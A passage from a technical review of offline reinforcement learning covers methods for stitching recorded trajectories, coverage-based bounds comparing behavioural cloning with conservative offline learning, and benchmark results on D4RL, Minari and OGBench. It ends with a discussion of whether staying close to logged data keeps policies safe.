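With four boxes, every method's test score fell further below its training score as more boxes started in place during training. Bootstrapped DQN held up best, but CRL still did well when it had to move only three of the four boxes in training. In a comparison of all five agents on three boxes, with one in place during training, four agents had small gaps between training and test scores, including the Monte Carlo versions of C-learning and CRL. Monte Carlo DQN did poorly throughout, probably because it explored badly.

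The researchers conclude that Monte Carlo methods can stitch, most likely because of how the network represents states. They did not examine those representations, and another possible explanation is that the agents practiced the test task by chance during training. The researchers write that training never involves moving all three boxes, which is true of the goals they set. But the agent can apparently pick up a box that is already on its target, and the researchers kept its choices about as random as an even pick among three of the six actions. All the methods also learn, at least partly, from later states of an episode as though these had been the goal, so an agent that happened to move all three boxes would have practiced the test task. The paper does not report how often this happened.

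The paper's strongest claim is that a critic's size matters more for stitching than the choice between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning. The researchers infer this from comparing a small critic, with two layers of 256 units, to a large one, with eight layers of 1,024 units and roughly a hundred times as many weights. The large critic raised test scores and narrowed the gap between training and testing for both learning rules. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and bootstrapped C-learning gained most.

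However, they tried the large critic only on Few-to-Many, where most Monte Carlo agents were already doing well, and not on Quarters, where Monte Carlo methods failed even with one box. A larger critic would not obviously help there. As with QHyer, a Monte Carlo learner that fits the log exactly finds no path from A to D, and a larger network can fit the log more closely.

In Few-to-Many, a quasimetric version of CRL learned more slowly and succeeded less often than the ordinary one. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ by direction, as when walking uphill takes longer than walking down. The estimated distance from A to D can then never exceed the distance from A to E plus that from E to D, which should favor joining fragments. The researchers think the extra structure was unnecessary because every trip on the grid takes equally long in both directions.

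All of these agents learned online, by acting and observing the results. Three boxes and an agent on the five-by-five grid have about 65,000 possible arrangements, counting those where the agent is carrying a box, so 500 million transitions would allow an average of about 7,700 visits to each. A typical offline maze dataset has about a million transitions in a continuous space. An online agent can also correct its mistakes by trying actions out, which an offline learner cannot do, however large its critic. The experiments therefore leave open whether a larger network would help an offline learner. The researchers also stress that their environment is simple, with few actions and a single kind of reward.

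### Adding new moves to the log

The other approach changes the data. *BATS* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) treats the log as an environment containing only the recorded states and transitions. Planning in this environment is reliable but nearly pointless if states are continuous, because almost every state has only one transition out of it, so BATS adds more.

Suppose the maze is a continuous space, in which travelers from A pass through a point $E_1$ and travelers from C pass through a nearby point $E_2$. Only $E_2$ has a recorded exit to D. BATS searches for a chain of recorded moves with one short gap, such as the move from A to $E_1$ followed by a hop to $E_2$. It considers only destinations worth more than the state the current best policy would reach in the same number of steps. Here that policy goes to F, where the journey ends, while $E_2$ is worth 5.

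BATS then uses a model of the environment, trained on the log to predict the next state, to look for an action that takes a traveler from A to within a set distance of $E_2$. If it finds one, it adds the move to the table. The move earns its predicted reward of 2, minus a penalty that grows with the remaining gap. After a Bellman backup on the enlarged table, the move is worth 7 minus the penalty, so it beats going to F if the penalty is below 3. BATS repeats these steps, then generates journeys from the best policy in the table and trains a clone on them.

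Char and colleagues prove that the policy's true value lies between the table's value with the penalty subtracted and its value with the penalty added. With a penalty of 0.5, the joined route is worth between 6.5 and 7.5, so it must beat F. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a model that is accurate over short distances, perfect cloning, and a penalty larger than any difference in value between the state where the move really ends and the state where the table puts it.

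A test on a simulated car that must rock its way out of a valley shows why it helps to keep mostly recorded moves. The log contained five expert trajectories among mostly random actions. Cloning the log failed, but cloning the trajectories from BATS scored 95, where 90 counts as solving the task. Replaying one joined trajectory in the real environment went almost as planned, but the learned model's predictions for the same actions were badly wrong within 100 steps. BATS can use such a model because it needs accurate predictions only across short gaps.

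### Is the connection really there?

Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, add new actions but no new states. At each step of a recorded trajectory, they ask whether a different recorded state $\hat s'$ could have followed $s$ in place of the actual next state $s'$. The replacement must pass two tests:

$$\min_i \hat p_i(\hat s'\mid s)\;>\;\max_i \hat p_i(s'\mid s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\hat s')>V(s')$$

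Each $\hat p_i$ is the prediction of one network in a group trained to predict the next state. The lowest likelihood that any network assigns to $\hat s'$ must exceed the highest likelihood that any network assigns to the actual next state. Another network then generates an action leading from $s$ to $\hat s'$, and a separate one estimates the reward. The new trajectory replaces the old one only if its total reward is more than 10 percent higher.

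The first test is strict, but it partly measures how common a move is, not only whether it is possible. The networks predict the next state from the current one without knowing the action, so their predictions also reflect what people usually did. In the maze, 82 percent of travelers at E went to B, and D would fail the test as a replacement for B because it is less common. This matters less in continuous tasks, where states rarely repeat, but the test still favors common moves over rare good ones.

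If two trajectories are far apart, a single action cannot connect them. *DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) generates a longer bridge from the end of a low-reward trajectory to the start of a high-reward one, using a diffusion model, which creates its output by gradually removing noise. The model first generates a possible continuation of the low-reward trajectory. The method finds the state in this continuation that is most similar to the start of the high-reward trajectory and uses its position to set the number of steps in the bridge. The model then fills in the states between, and other networks add actions and rewards.

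As a check, another network predicts the result of each generated action, and the researchers discard the bridge if any predicted state is too far from the generated one. On the simulated robot Hopper, results were worse without this check in every case, and using a fixed length of 40 steps instead of the estimated length could give lower scores than the original data alone.

Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *Needlework*, avoid generating states because their data consists of camera images and joint readings from robots. Their method, NEEDLE, learns from short stretches of recordings, which show how to get from one observation to another and how many steps it takes, even when the recorded attempt failed. They train one network on these stretches to propose actions that lead from a starting observation to a goal observation, and a second network, the verifier, to predict whether and when the proposed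 actions will reach the goal. The verifier also learns from mismatched examples, which pair recorded actions with a goal too far away to reach in time or with a goal from another recording. The researchers set its acceptance threshold on held-out recordings to keep false approvals rare.

In *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) learn a map on which the straight-line distance between two states estimates the fewest steps from one to the other. They then group the recorded states into clusters and link clusters that are close together on the map. When the agent acts, a shortest-path algorithm picks the next cluster and a policy trained on short stretches of the log takes the agent toward it, so the connecting actions are not written out in advance.

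Each link depends on an estimated distance, and the data may contain no trajectory that follows it. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, which suits an open maze but would misrepresent a ledge that a robot can drop from and cannot climb.

### Which joins are worth making?

A possible join may lead somewhere worse, so most of these methods still use bootstrapped values to find the good ones. BATS runs the Bellman backup on a table of every available move, so the maximum never includes an untried action that a network happens to overrate. Hepburn and Montana train their value function by bootstrapping on the current data, which amounts to one round of policy improvement, then retrain it on the improved data, for five rounds in all. Baek and colleagues learn their distances with the expectile loss on recorded next states, which favors next states reached by luck.

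DiffStitch and NEEDLE need no bootstrapped values to choose a join. DiffStitch compares the recorded rewards of whole trajectories. NEEDLE counts steps. Suppose a successful recording $i$ has $T_i-t$ steps left at the point where the join begins, and another successful recording $j$ has $T_j-t'$ steps left at the point where the join ends. A bridge of $\ell$ steps then saves

$$\Delta=(T_i-t)-\big[\ell+(T_j-t')\big]$$

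Ren and colleagues keep only bridges that save time. If the first recording has 60 steps left, the second has 30 and the bridge takes 8, the join saves 22 steps. If the first recording failed, they choose the bridge that gives the shortest total path to a success.

These methods can choose useful joins without bootstrapped values, but the calculation covers only one join at a time because it assumes that the robot will follow the second recording to its end. Suppose switching to that recording saves no time alone but brings the robot to a point where it could switch to a third and finish much sooner. A Bellman backup would pass this benefit back to the first switch, but NEEDLE would reject that switch. A policy trained on NEEDLE's data can still use several bridges in a row, as long as each one saves time alone.

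### How much do the joined trajectories add?

The table compares each method's score with that of a method trained without the joins. The averages for Hepburn and Montana's method come from an earlier paper, *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Task and data | Score without the joins | Score with the joins |
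|---|---|---|---|
| Char and colleagues | Maze2D, medium maze | 30.3 (cloning) | 133.6 |
| Char and colleagues | Maze2D, large maze | 5.0 (cloning) | 107.7 |
| Hepburn and Montana | Simulated robots, half-trained and expert data | 77.1 (cloning) | 96.8 |
| Hepburn and Montana | Simulated robots, replayed training data | 34.3 (cloning) | 50.5 |
| Hepburn and Montana | Simulated robots, expert data | 104.3 (cloning) | 104.6 |
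| Li and colleagues | Simulated robots, nine datasets | 79.5 (Implicit Q-learning) | 83.8 |
| Li and colleagues | The same nine datasets | 75.4 (TD3+BC) | 80.2 |
| Li and colleagues | The same nine datasets | 73.1 (Decision Transformer) | 76.1 |
| Baek and colleagues | Giant AntMaze, short fragments | 1.0 (HIQL) | 88.3 |

Not all of these gains come from joining fragments. In the Maze2D tasks, most competing policies reached the goal and then wandered away, because the controller that collected the data rarely stayed in one place. BATS avoided this by dropping the recorded moves that its best trajectories didn't use and by planning how to stay in place. On the large maze it scored 107.7, below the 150.3 of COMBO, a version of Conservative Q-learning that also trains on short imagined trajectories.

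Hepburn and Montana's method gains most from uneven data and almost nothing from expert data, as expected if joining causes the gains. To test whether better use of the existing moves would be enough, they compared three methods on Hopper's mixture of half-trained and expert data. Plain cloning scored 62.3, cloning weighted by estimated value scored 66.0, and cloning the joined trajectories scored 94.8. The earlier paper reports the best of several saved versions of each policy. If the researchers chose that version by test score, the result benefits from trial runs that a strictly offline learner could not make.

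Decision Transformer provides the clearest test of DiffStitch because it does not bootstrap. DiffStitch raised its average score by three points, with little or no change on some datasets. The joins helped more when data was scarce, raising the average score from 69 to 83.9 on a random fifth of the data from two tasks.

The largest difference in the table comes from Baek and colleagues' graph method. HIQL, which learns to choose intermediate goals instead of searching for them, scored 67.3 in the giant maze when trained on long journeys and 1.0 when trained only on short fragments. The graph method scored 77.6 on long journeys and 88.3 on short fragments. Baek and colleagues build the graph only from states where the recorded robot was making efficient progress. Without that filter, the score on short fragments fell to 75.3, so most of the advantage comes from the rest of the method. With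 camera images as input, the score on short fragments was 55.8.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on two real tasks, folding a sweater and putting dishes in a rack. Its success rate was higher than the best competing method's by 24 percentage points on the first task and 18 on the second. The competitors included a method that joins trajectories explicitly and one that chooses actions by learned values. Two competing policies failed mainly by repeating a clumsy motion from the demonstrations. Each policy had 50 attempts per task, so the standard error of a difference between two success rates could be as high as 10 points. The gains are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

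### What invented actions can cost

The algorithms described earlier protect a learner by keeping it close to recorded actions. Joined data weakens that protection because it contains actions that nobody took in those states, so a policy that takes only actions in its dataset may still do something no one has tried. TD3+BC, for example, pulls its policy toward all the actions in the data, including the invented ones. The learner cannot distinguish invented actions from recorded ones unless the researchers label them.

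How much this matters depends on the model used to approve the connection. If no robot in the log hit a wall, the model has little evidence that walls stop robots and may approve a move through one. The checks described above catch some of these errors, but the checking networks are trained on the same log as the networks that propose the moves.

Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse, even if the checker is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate connections are possible. A checker that approves 90 percent of the possible ones and 1 percent of the impossible ones would approve 90 possible connections and 99 impossible ones, so more than half of the new connections would be impossible. If the program keeps those with the largest predicted gain, it may favor the impossible ones, since an impossible shortcut usually looks better than a possible one. This is why NEEDLE's threshold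 is set to limit false approvals rather than to maximize the number of connections.

The experiments also suggest using generated data sparingly. Li and colleagues varied the ratio of original to generated data on one task, controlling a simulated running robot. With generated data alone, all three learning algorithms scored about zero. TD3+BC and Implicit Q-learning did best with four parts original data to one part generated, but scored only about two points higher than with the original data alone.

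Ren and colleagues keep the original demonstrations when they add their bridges, and they train on each new sequence only up to the end of its bridge. Beyond that point, the recorded actions may no longer fit, because the robot may arrive slightly off target. Removing these safeguards generally lowered the success rate.

An invented action can also reach the right state but lose too much reward. In the car example, the planner was designed only to reach the next state accurately, so it sometimes used large bursts of force that the task penalizes. The clone smoothed out some of these bursts and did better than the plan in some states.

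Another difficulty is that BATS assumes each action has one outcome, so it would record a lucky trip through a teleporter as a reliable move. Char and colleagues hope to extend it to random environments. They also report that joining fragments is hard in tasks with many dimensions. The distance measure their proof relies on worked for the car but not in their other experiments.

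## When does joining fragments beat cloning, and by how much?

Every method of joining fragments relies on estimates of values, distances or untried moves, and these can be wrong. Cloning needs no such estimates, so a practitioner with a good log may prefer it. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out which logs give offline learning a better guarantee than cloning, then tested their predictions on simulated robots and Atari games.

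### How well the log covers the best policy

Their analysis describes a log by one number, the coverage coefficient $C^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log's records that show the same pair. Then $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\le\;C^*\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

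If the optimal policy produced the log, the two shares are equal and $C^*=1$. In the hundred-trajectory example, the optimal policy sends all 100 travelers from E to D, but only 10 of the recorded travelers made that move, so the ratio is 10. Finished journeys count as waiting at their last stop, which makes all journeys equally long. The ratio is 2 for the move from A to E and 1 for the move from C to E. $C^*$ is the largest of these, 10.

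$C^*$ is finite even though nobody went from A through E to D, because it is defined over single moves rather than whole journeys. It also covers only moves that the optimal policy makes, so it can be low even when the log leaves most of the environment unexplored.

### What each method can guarantee

Suppose that no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, as in a task that a robot either completes or fails. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $N$ the number of recorded transitions, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a reward still matters. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Kumar and colleagues bound the shortfall against the optimal policy as follows:

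$$\text{Cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{Conservative offline learning:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

The clone in this analysis copies the recorded move frequencies and acts at random in states missing from the log. The offline method runs the Bellman backup but subtracts from each reward a penalty that is larger for moves with fewer records.

A bigger log shrinks every term except $(C^*-1)H/2$. That term measures how far the logged behavior is from the best behavior, and more data of the same kind only makes the clone a more faithful copy. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and $C^*=1.01$, the bounds are:

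| Recorded transitions | Cloning | Conservative offline learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With a million transitions, the upper bound on the shortfall is 0.50 + 0.01 for cloning and about 0.10 + 0.01 for offline reinforcement learning. A clone's actual shortfall may be much smaller than 0.51.

A clone can lose half of the return, as in the example of a walker on a ridge. Each step along the ridge pays 0.01, so with a discount of 0.99 a perfect walker earns a return of 1. In the log, 1 percent of the recorded steps go over the edge, and each time someone puts the walker back. $C^*$ is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The clone also steps off 1 percent of the time, but nobody puts it back, so it earns about 0.50. An offline learner can learn from the log that stepping off pays nothing, so it stays on the ridge.

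The clone would lose far less if the log held uninterrupted journeys from the same starting points and no reward were negative. The log would then contain every move of the best policy at least $1/C^*$ times as often as the best policy makes it, so the log's average return would be at least $1/C^*$ of the best. A perfect clone earns the log's average, so with $C^*=1.01$ it would fall short by at most about 1% of the best return. The large gap therefore requires a log collected under different conditions from those the policy will face, for example with someone correcting the mistakes.

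### Expert data and critical states

When $C^*$ is exactly 1, cloning instead has the smaller bound. In the example with a million transitions, cloning's bound is 0.01 and the offline bound is still 0.11. The two bounds are equal when $C^*$ is about 1.002.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do better than cloning in general on perfect data. For any learner, there is some task where its expected shortfall is at least of the order of $|S|H/N$, which cloning already achieves up to logarithmic factors. All of the error comes from states that the expert never visited during recording, so the logged rewards cannot help there either.

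Real demonstrations are seldom perfect, and even a perfect expert can leave $C^*$ above 1 if the policy later starts from different places than the expert did. In an AntMaze test, researchers trained cloning and Conservative Q-learning (CQL) on expert journeys through the medium maze. Cloning succeeded 53.2 percent of the time and CQL, after tuning, 55.9 percent. When the expert's journeys began from more varied places, cloning scored 55.2 percent and CQL 67.0 percent.

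Offline learning may also do better on near-perfect data if only a few decisions matter. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways, but it must close its gripper correctly. A robot in a wide tunnel has many acceptable directions, but it must line up precisely with a narrow doorway. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if a large set of actions is nearly as good as the best one:

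$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{H}\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ in that set.}$$

All other states are *critical*. At a non-critical state, the learner can use rewards to identify the acceptable actions and take any of them. The clone doesn't use rewards, so it has to reproduce the expert's mixture of actions from a limited number of examples.

The formal result assumes that every policy spends at most a fraction $1/H$ of its time in critical states, which is one step in a hundred when $H=100$. Under this assumption, the shortfall of one offline method is at most of the same order as cloning's. The proof also assumes that the log contains every action in every state a minimum number of times. An expert's log would not contain the bad actions, so the result supports the intuition but does not settle the case of pure demonstrations.

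In a small test on 10-by-10 grids, cloning did best with perfect data, but the offline methods did better than cloning when the starting positions changed. One of the grids was a cliff walk, where every state is critical because a single wrong step loses the reward.

### Noisy demonstrations can beat clean ones

An expert's log also lacks data on what happens off the expert's path. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a noisy log gives enough probability to every move that the best policy makes reasonably often, the offline bound grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, while the bound for cloning an expert grows in proportion to the horizon. Making a task four times as long would roughly double the offline bound and quadruple the cloning bound.

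They tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects or opens a drawer before grasping something. The noisy data came from scripted experts that sometimes failed. The datasets were the same size, and the scores are success rates in percent:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL without tuning, expert data | CQL with tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
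| Open, then grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Changing the data helped CQL more than tuning did. On the longest task, its success rate rose from 23.5 to 85.7 percent when the demonstrations included failures. The researchers did not report results for cloning on the noisy data, but a cloned policy would have copied the failures too.

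The same study compared the methods on seven Atari games, which can last 27,000 steps. Tuned CQL did better than cloning when both learned from expert play, and CQL trained on noisy expert data did better still. A method with a single round of policy improvement fell well short of CQL on the noisy data, even though the researchers used trial runs to tune that method and not CQL. This fits the maze result, where one round never finds the best path. The comparison dates from 2022 and used one offline algorithm, so it is mainly early evidence that these gains extend beyond mazes.

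### The ceiling set by the log

The offline guarantee requires $C^*$ to be finite. If the best policy takes an action that never appears in the log, the ratio for that action is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

If the ten travelers from C had never set out, the log would contain no move from E to D, and a cautious learner starting at A could do no better than go to F for a return of 4. If E also had an exit worth 50 that nobody had ever taken, the learner would have no evidence for choosing it. At most, it can approach the best policy whose every move appears in the log, which is the limit in Fujimoto and colleagues' guarantee, described earlier.

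With the full log, the ceiling in the maze is 7. Reaching a ceiling takes more data when the necessary moves are rare. The offline bound depends on $N$ only through $C^*|S|H/N$, so a log with $C^*=10$ needs ten times as many transitions as an expert's log for the same guarantee.

### Learning to schedule from random choices

The job-shop scheduling study described earlier shows how far coverage can make up for poor data. van Remmerden and colleagues score a schedule by how much longer it takes than the best known one, in percent, so lower is better. They tested a version of the problem in which several machines can do the same step. The learned policies either built one schedule or built 100 and kept the shortest:

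| Source of the training schedules | Score of the source itself | Cloning, one schedule | Offline method, one schedule | Cloning, best of 100 | Offline method, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispatching rules | 14.1 | 29.1 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Random choices | 28.2 | 21.9 | 10.7 | 13.2 | 5.9 |

Trained on random schedules, the offline method roughly halved cloning's excess time. On schedules from the genetic algorithm, which were already good, the two methods performed almost equally when each built one schedule. The offline method needed its 100 attempts to beat the genetic algorithm, since a single schedule from its policy was much worse than 6.7. Trying 100 schedules is legitimate here because a program can compute each schedule's length before any machine starts.

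To find out what made a dataset useful, the researchers counted the different state-action pairs in each one. The random data had 7.7 times as many as the data from dispatching rules. Across their datasets, excess time had a rank correlation of −0.95 with this count and no significant relation to the average quality of the trajectories. Implicit Q-learning, however, did worst on the random data. It never evaluates untried actions, so the researchers suggest that coverage matters most for methods that do.

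Random data beat the other sources by only one or two percentage points, and in a separate test on the smallest problems the difference was within the variation between runs.

That test also varied the conditions under which the learner worked, again with one schedule per problem:

| Change to the training data | Random choices | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Reward only at the end of each schedule | 13.7 | 12.9 |
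| Every negative reward replaced by −1 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| A 10 percent chance of cutting off the trajectory at each step | 39.1 | 38.0 |

Giving a single reward per trajectory lowered performance by only one or two points, so the backup could still pass the final result to earlier decisions. Cutting trajectories short lowered it far more. These problems take about 50 decisions, so only about one trajectory in 200 would have reached the end, and the log contained little data on the later stages of a schedule.

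### Walking robots and mazes in D4RL

On the standard benchmark *D4RL*, the size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Scores there run from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, list results for several methods on its datasets, which average as follows:

| Tasks | Cloning | Decision Transformer | TD3+BC | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
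|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, nine datasets | 64.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 77.0 |
| AntMaze, small maze, two datasets | 82.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| AntMaze, medium and large mazes, four datasets | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 36.4 | 57.1 |
| Kitchen tasks, two datasets | 50.4 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| Robot hand, six datasets | 34.8 | 30.9 | 0.3 | 15.6 | 19.7 |

On the walking and running tasks, Decision Transformer scored within about five points of CQL. A good gait repeats the same few movements, so a log with some good running contains most of what a policy needs. The gap was wider on data from a program's whole training history, which mixes clumsy and skilled behavior. Decision Transformer averaged 61.7 on that data, and CQL averaged 72.6.

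Cloning matched the best methods in the small AntMaze, but both it and Decision Transformer almost always failed in the larger ones. TD3+BC also failed there even though it uses bootstrapped values, so learning values is not enough without a policy that can act on them. As noted earlier, most of the test pairs already occur together in the data, so these failures are weak evidence about joins that no trajectory contains.

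### The same tasks, recorded again

The maze results changed a good deal when researchers collected the data afresh. The original datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, a library for sharing reinforcement learning data, rebuilt the *D4RL* tasks on current software and ran six standard methods on them. One was AWAC, which clones recorded actions with more weight on those with higher learned values. In the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, the averages were:

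| Method | Original data, as listed by Zhang and colleagues | Regenerated data, from Younis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.5 | 22.3 |
| TD3+BC | 3.5 | 34.7 |
| CQL | 36.4 | 16.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 57.1 | 29.0 |
| AWAC | not listed | 60.0 |

Cloning no longer collapsed, and the gap between it and Implicit Q-learning shrank from 57 points to 7. The best offline method, which was not Implicit Q-learning, still led cloning by almost 38 points. In the large maze, AWAC scored 86.7 to cloning's 20.0 on one dataset and 26.7 to cloning's 16.0 on the other.

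Younis and colleagues say that a new implementation of the maze and new trajectories from the planner that steered the robot could explain the change. They also kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for each method on the old data, and they report the best version of each policy from its training run. Picking the best version requires trial runs and favors methods whose scores swing widely during training. They describe the scores as sanity checks, not a ranking.

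In the same collection, cloning nearly matched the best of the six methods on new walking and running data, averaging 82.3, 95.4 and 85.0 on three robots, compared with 84.6, 96.1 and 86.1. Each of these datasets came from an agent at a single level of skill, so there was little to combine.

### Long journeys, short fragments and noise in OGBench

OGBench collects several kinds of data in each maze to separate the sources of difficulty. Its *navigate* datasets contain long trajectories, its *stitch* datasets contain short ones that a policy must join to reach a distant goal, and its *explore* datasets contain noisy wandering. The score is the percentage of trials in which the agent reaches its goal.

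Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared goal-conditioned cloning with seven methods that use learned values or distances, including their own:

| Maze and data | Cloning | HIQL | Dutenhefner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large, navigate | 24 | 91 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot, large, stitch | 3 | 67 | 86 |
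| Four-legged robot, large, explore | 0 | 4 | 72 |
| Four-legged robot, giant, navigate | 0 | 65 | 78 |
| Four-legged robot, giant, stitch | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Humanoid robot, giant, stitch | 0 | 3 | 63 |
| Moving point, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The gains over cloning are large, but HIQL also fails almost completely when trained on short fragments from a giant maze, partly because of the discount. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a state 975 steps from the goal has a value only about 0.001 higher than one 1,000 steps away. Values in such a task range from 0 to −100, so a network's ordinary errors hide that difference.

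If the learner treats every ten steps as one, the difference rises to about 0.93. But near the goal, the longer stride shrinks the difference between being 50 steps away and being 25 steps away, from about 17 to 2.4. Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore learn values for several strides at once. Their scores vary between runs, and the paper gives both 72 and 87 for the same method on the large explore dataset.

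The graph planners from Baek and colleagues and from Bae and colleagues, described earlier, do better still on short fragments in the giant mazes.

The best method also changes with the task. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gave HIQL a more flexible policy network. The modified HIQL reached 97.0 percent with the moving point on short fragments in a medium maze, where cloning scored 27.6. In the large maze it scored 25.4, while a method built on learned distances scored 76.7.

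All of these methods still perform poorly when a robot arm must handle several objects. On 20 hard manipulation tasks in OGBench, the adaptive method from Zheng and colleagues had the best average success rate, at 12 percent. Their comparison did not include cloning.

### Where cloning wins

Cloning sometimes beats offline methods even on data that calls for joining fragments. Dutenhefner and colleagues tested cloning and seven other methods on an OGBench task in which a four-legged robot, using camera images as input, had to cross the large maze after training on short fragments. Cloning succeeded 24 percent of the time. Five of the others scored between 0 and 21 percent, and only HIQL (28 percent) and the team's own method (45 percent) did better.

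In the scheduling study, four other offline methods, including Implicit Q-learning and a version of TD3, did worse than cloning on data from the genetic algorithm when each built one schedule. Their schedules were between 19.9 and 30.9 percent too long, compared with 13.9 percent for cloning.

Results are less stable on human demonstrations with a robot hand. In the results that Zhang and colleagues list for turning a pen, cloning scored 109.9 and Implicit Q-learning scored 71.5. On the regenerated version of the task, Younis and colleagues found 56.9 for cloning and 64.0 for Implicit Q-learning. Cloning led by 38 points in the first comparison and trailed by 7 in the second, so a single comparison on a small set of human demonstrations is weak evidence about which method is better.

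Tuning matters as much as the choice of method. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with cloning on eleven tasks with expert data. CQL scored higher on only one task with its default settings but on eight after tuning, though several of those eight differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods failed on one task. The researchers tuned CQL without trial runs, using only signs from the training process. For example, when the estimated values became extremely negative, they randomly switched off part of the value network during training to reduce overfitting. They reported the best version of cloning, which gave it an unfair advantage.

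Many practitioners will not get that much out of an offline method. Kumar and colleagues cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found cloning preferable when researchers can try out only a few policies before choosing one. In a hospital, doctors may not be able to safely try out any policies for comparison.

### If a program can read the environment's rules

Zhang and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is necessary when the environment's rules are available as source code. They gave the simulator's code and the recorded data to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running the GPT-6 Astra model. The agent wrote an ordinary program to choose actions but could not test it in the environment. During evaluation, the program ran without a language model and received the same observations as the other policies.

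| *D4RL* tasks | Best average among the learned policies | Program written by the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 62.0 (CQL) | 176.9 |
| AntMaze | 63.0 (Implicit Q-learning) | 71.7 |
| Kitchen tasks | 54.4 (Implicit Q-learning) | 90.2 |
| Simulated walking and running | 80.6 (CQL) | 59.9 |
| Robot hand | 34.8 (cloning) | 17.4 |

The written programs did best on tasks that mainly required planning a route or a sequence of subtasks, and worst on tasks that required precise control of a body. Results in AntMaze varied a lot between attempts. On one large-maze dataset, the three programs averaged 54.0 with a standard deviation of 37.7.

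The coding agent had the source code, which contains information that no log provides, so these scores do not show that it is better at learning from a log. In BabyAI, a set of tasks where an agent follows written instructions on a grid, the programs succeeded in every trial when the agent had no recorded demonstrations. The ceiling set by coverage applies to a learner whose only evidence is the log, but this agent could use the code to work out the results of moves that nobody had recorded.

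When the simulator's code is readable, this is a serious alternative to offline reinforcement learning on planning problems. It also makes the maze benchmarks weaker evidence that stitching is needed, since a program can solve many of them without joining any recorded fragments. Offline methods remain relevant where nobody has written the rules down. The doctors' log at Michigan Medicine, for example, came from patients, and there is no source code that specifies how a patient will respond to a diuretic.

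## Does staying within the data keep the policy safe?

The logged data limits how much reward a cautious offline learner can get, and it may also limit the harm the learner can do. People who record their work usually try to avoid disasters, so a policy that stays close to what they did might avoid the same disasters, even without a written rule against them.

### The case for yes

The best evidence for this comes from training on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took standard datasets and replaced the rewards in three ways. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. One of their tasks was Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, which should move forward quickly without falling. These are the scores of ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm, on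 a scale where 100 is expert performance:

| Hopper data | Log's average | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, random reward | ATAC, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behavior | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Half-trained program | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Replayed training data | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On data from the half-trained program, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. With a wrong reward, it was also safer than the recorded robot or the clone. It nearly always stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, while the recorded robot averaged 457 and the clone about 540. None of the wrong rewards encourages the robot to stay upright.

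This happens because pessimistic algorithms assign low values to whatever the log does not cover, and the Bellman backup passes those values back to earlier moves. Suppose every reward is zero, and a traveler can either follow a path that the log covers to its end or step onto a ledge. Some recorded travelers stepped onto the ledge, where a guard stopped them and ended the recording, so the log contains no moves from there. A pessimistic learner might value any move from the ledge at −10. The step onto the ledge then also gets −10, while the path keeps its value of 0, so the learner takes the path. A clone would step onto the ledge as often as the recorded travelers did.

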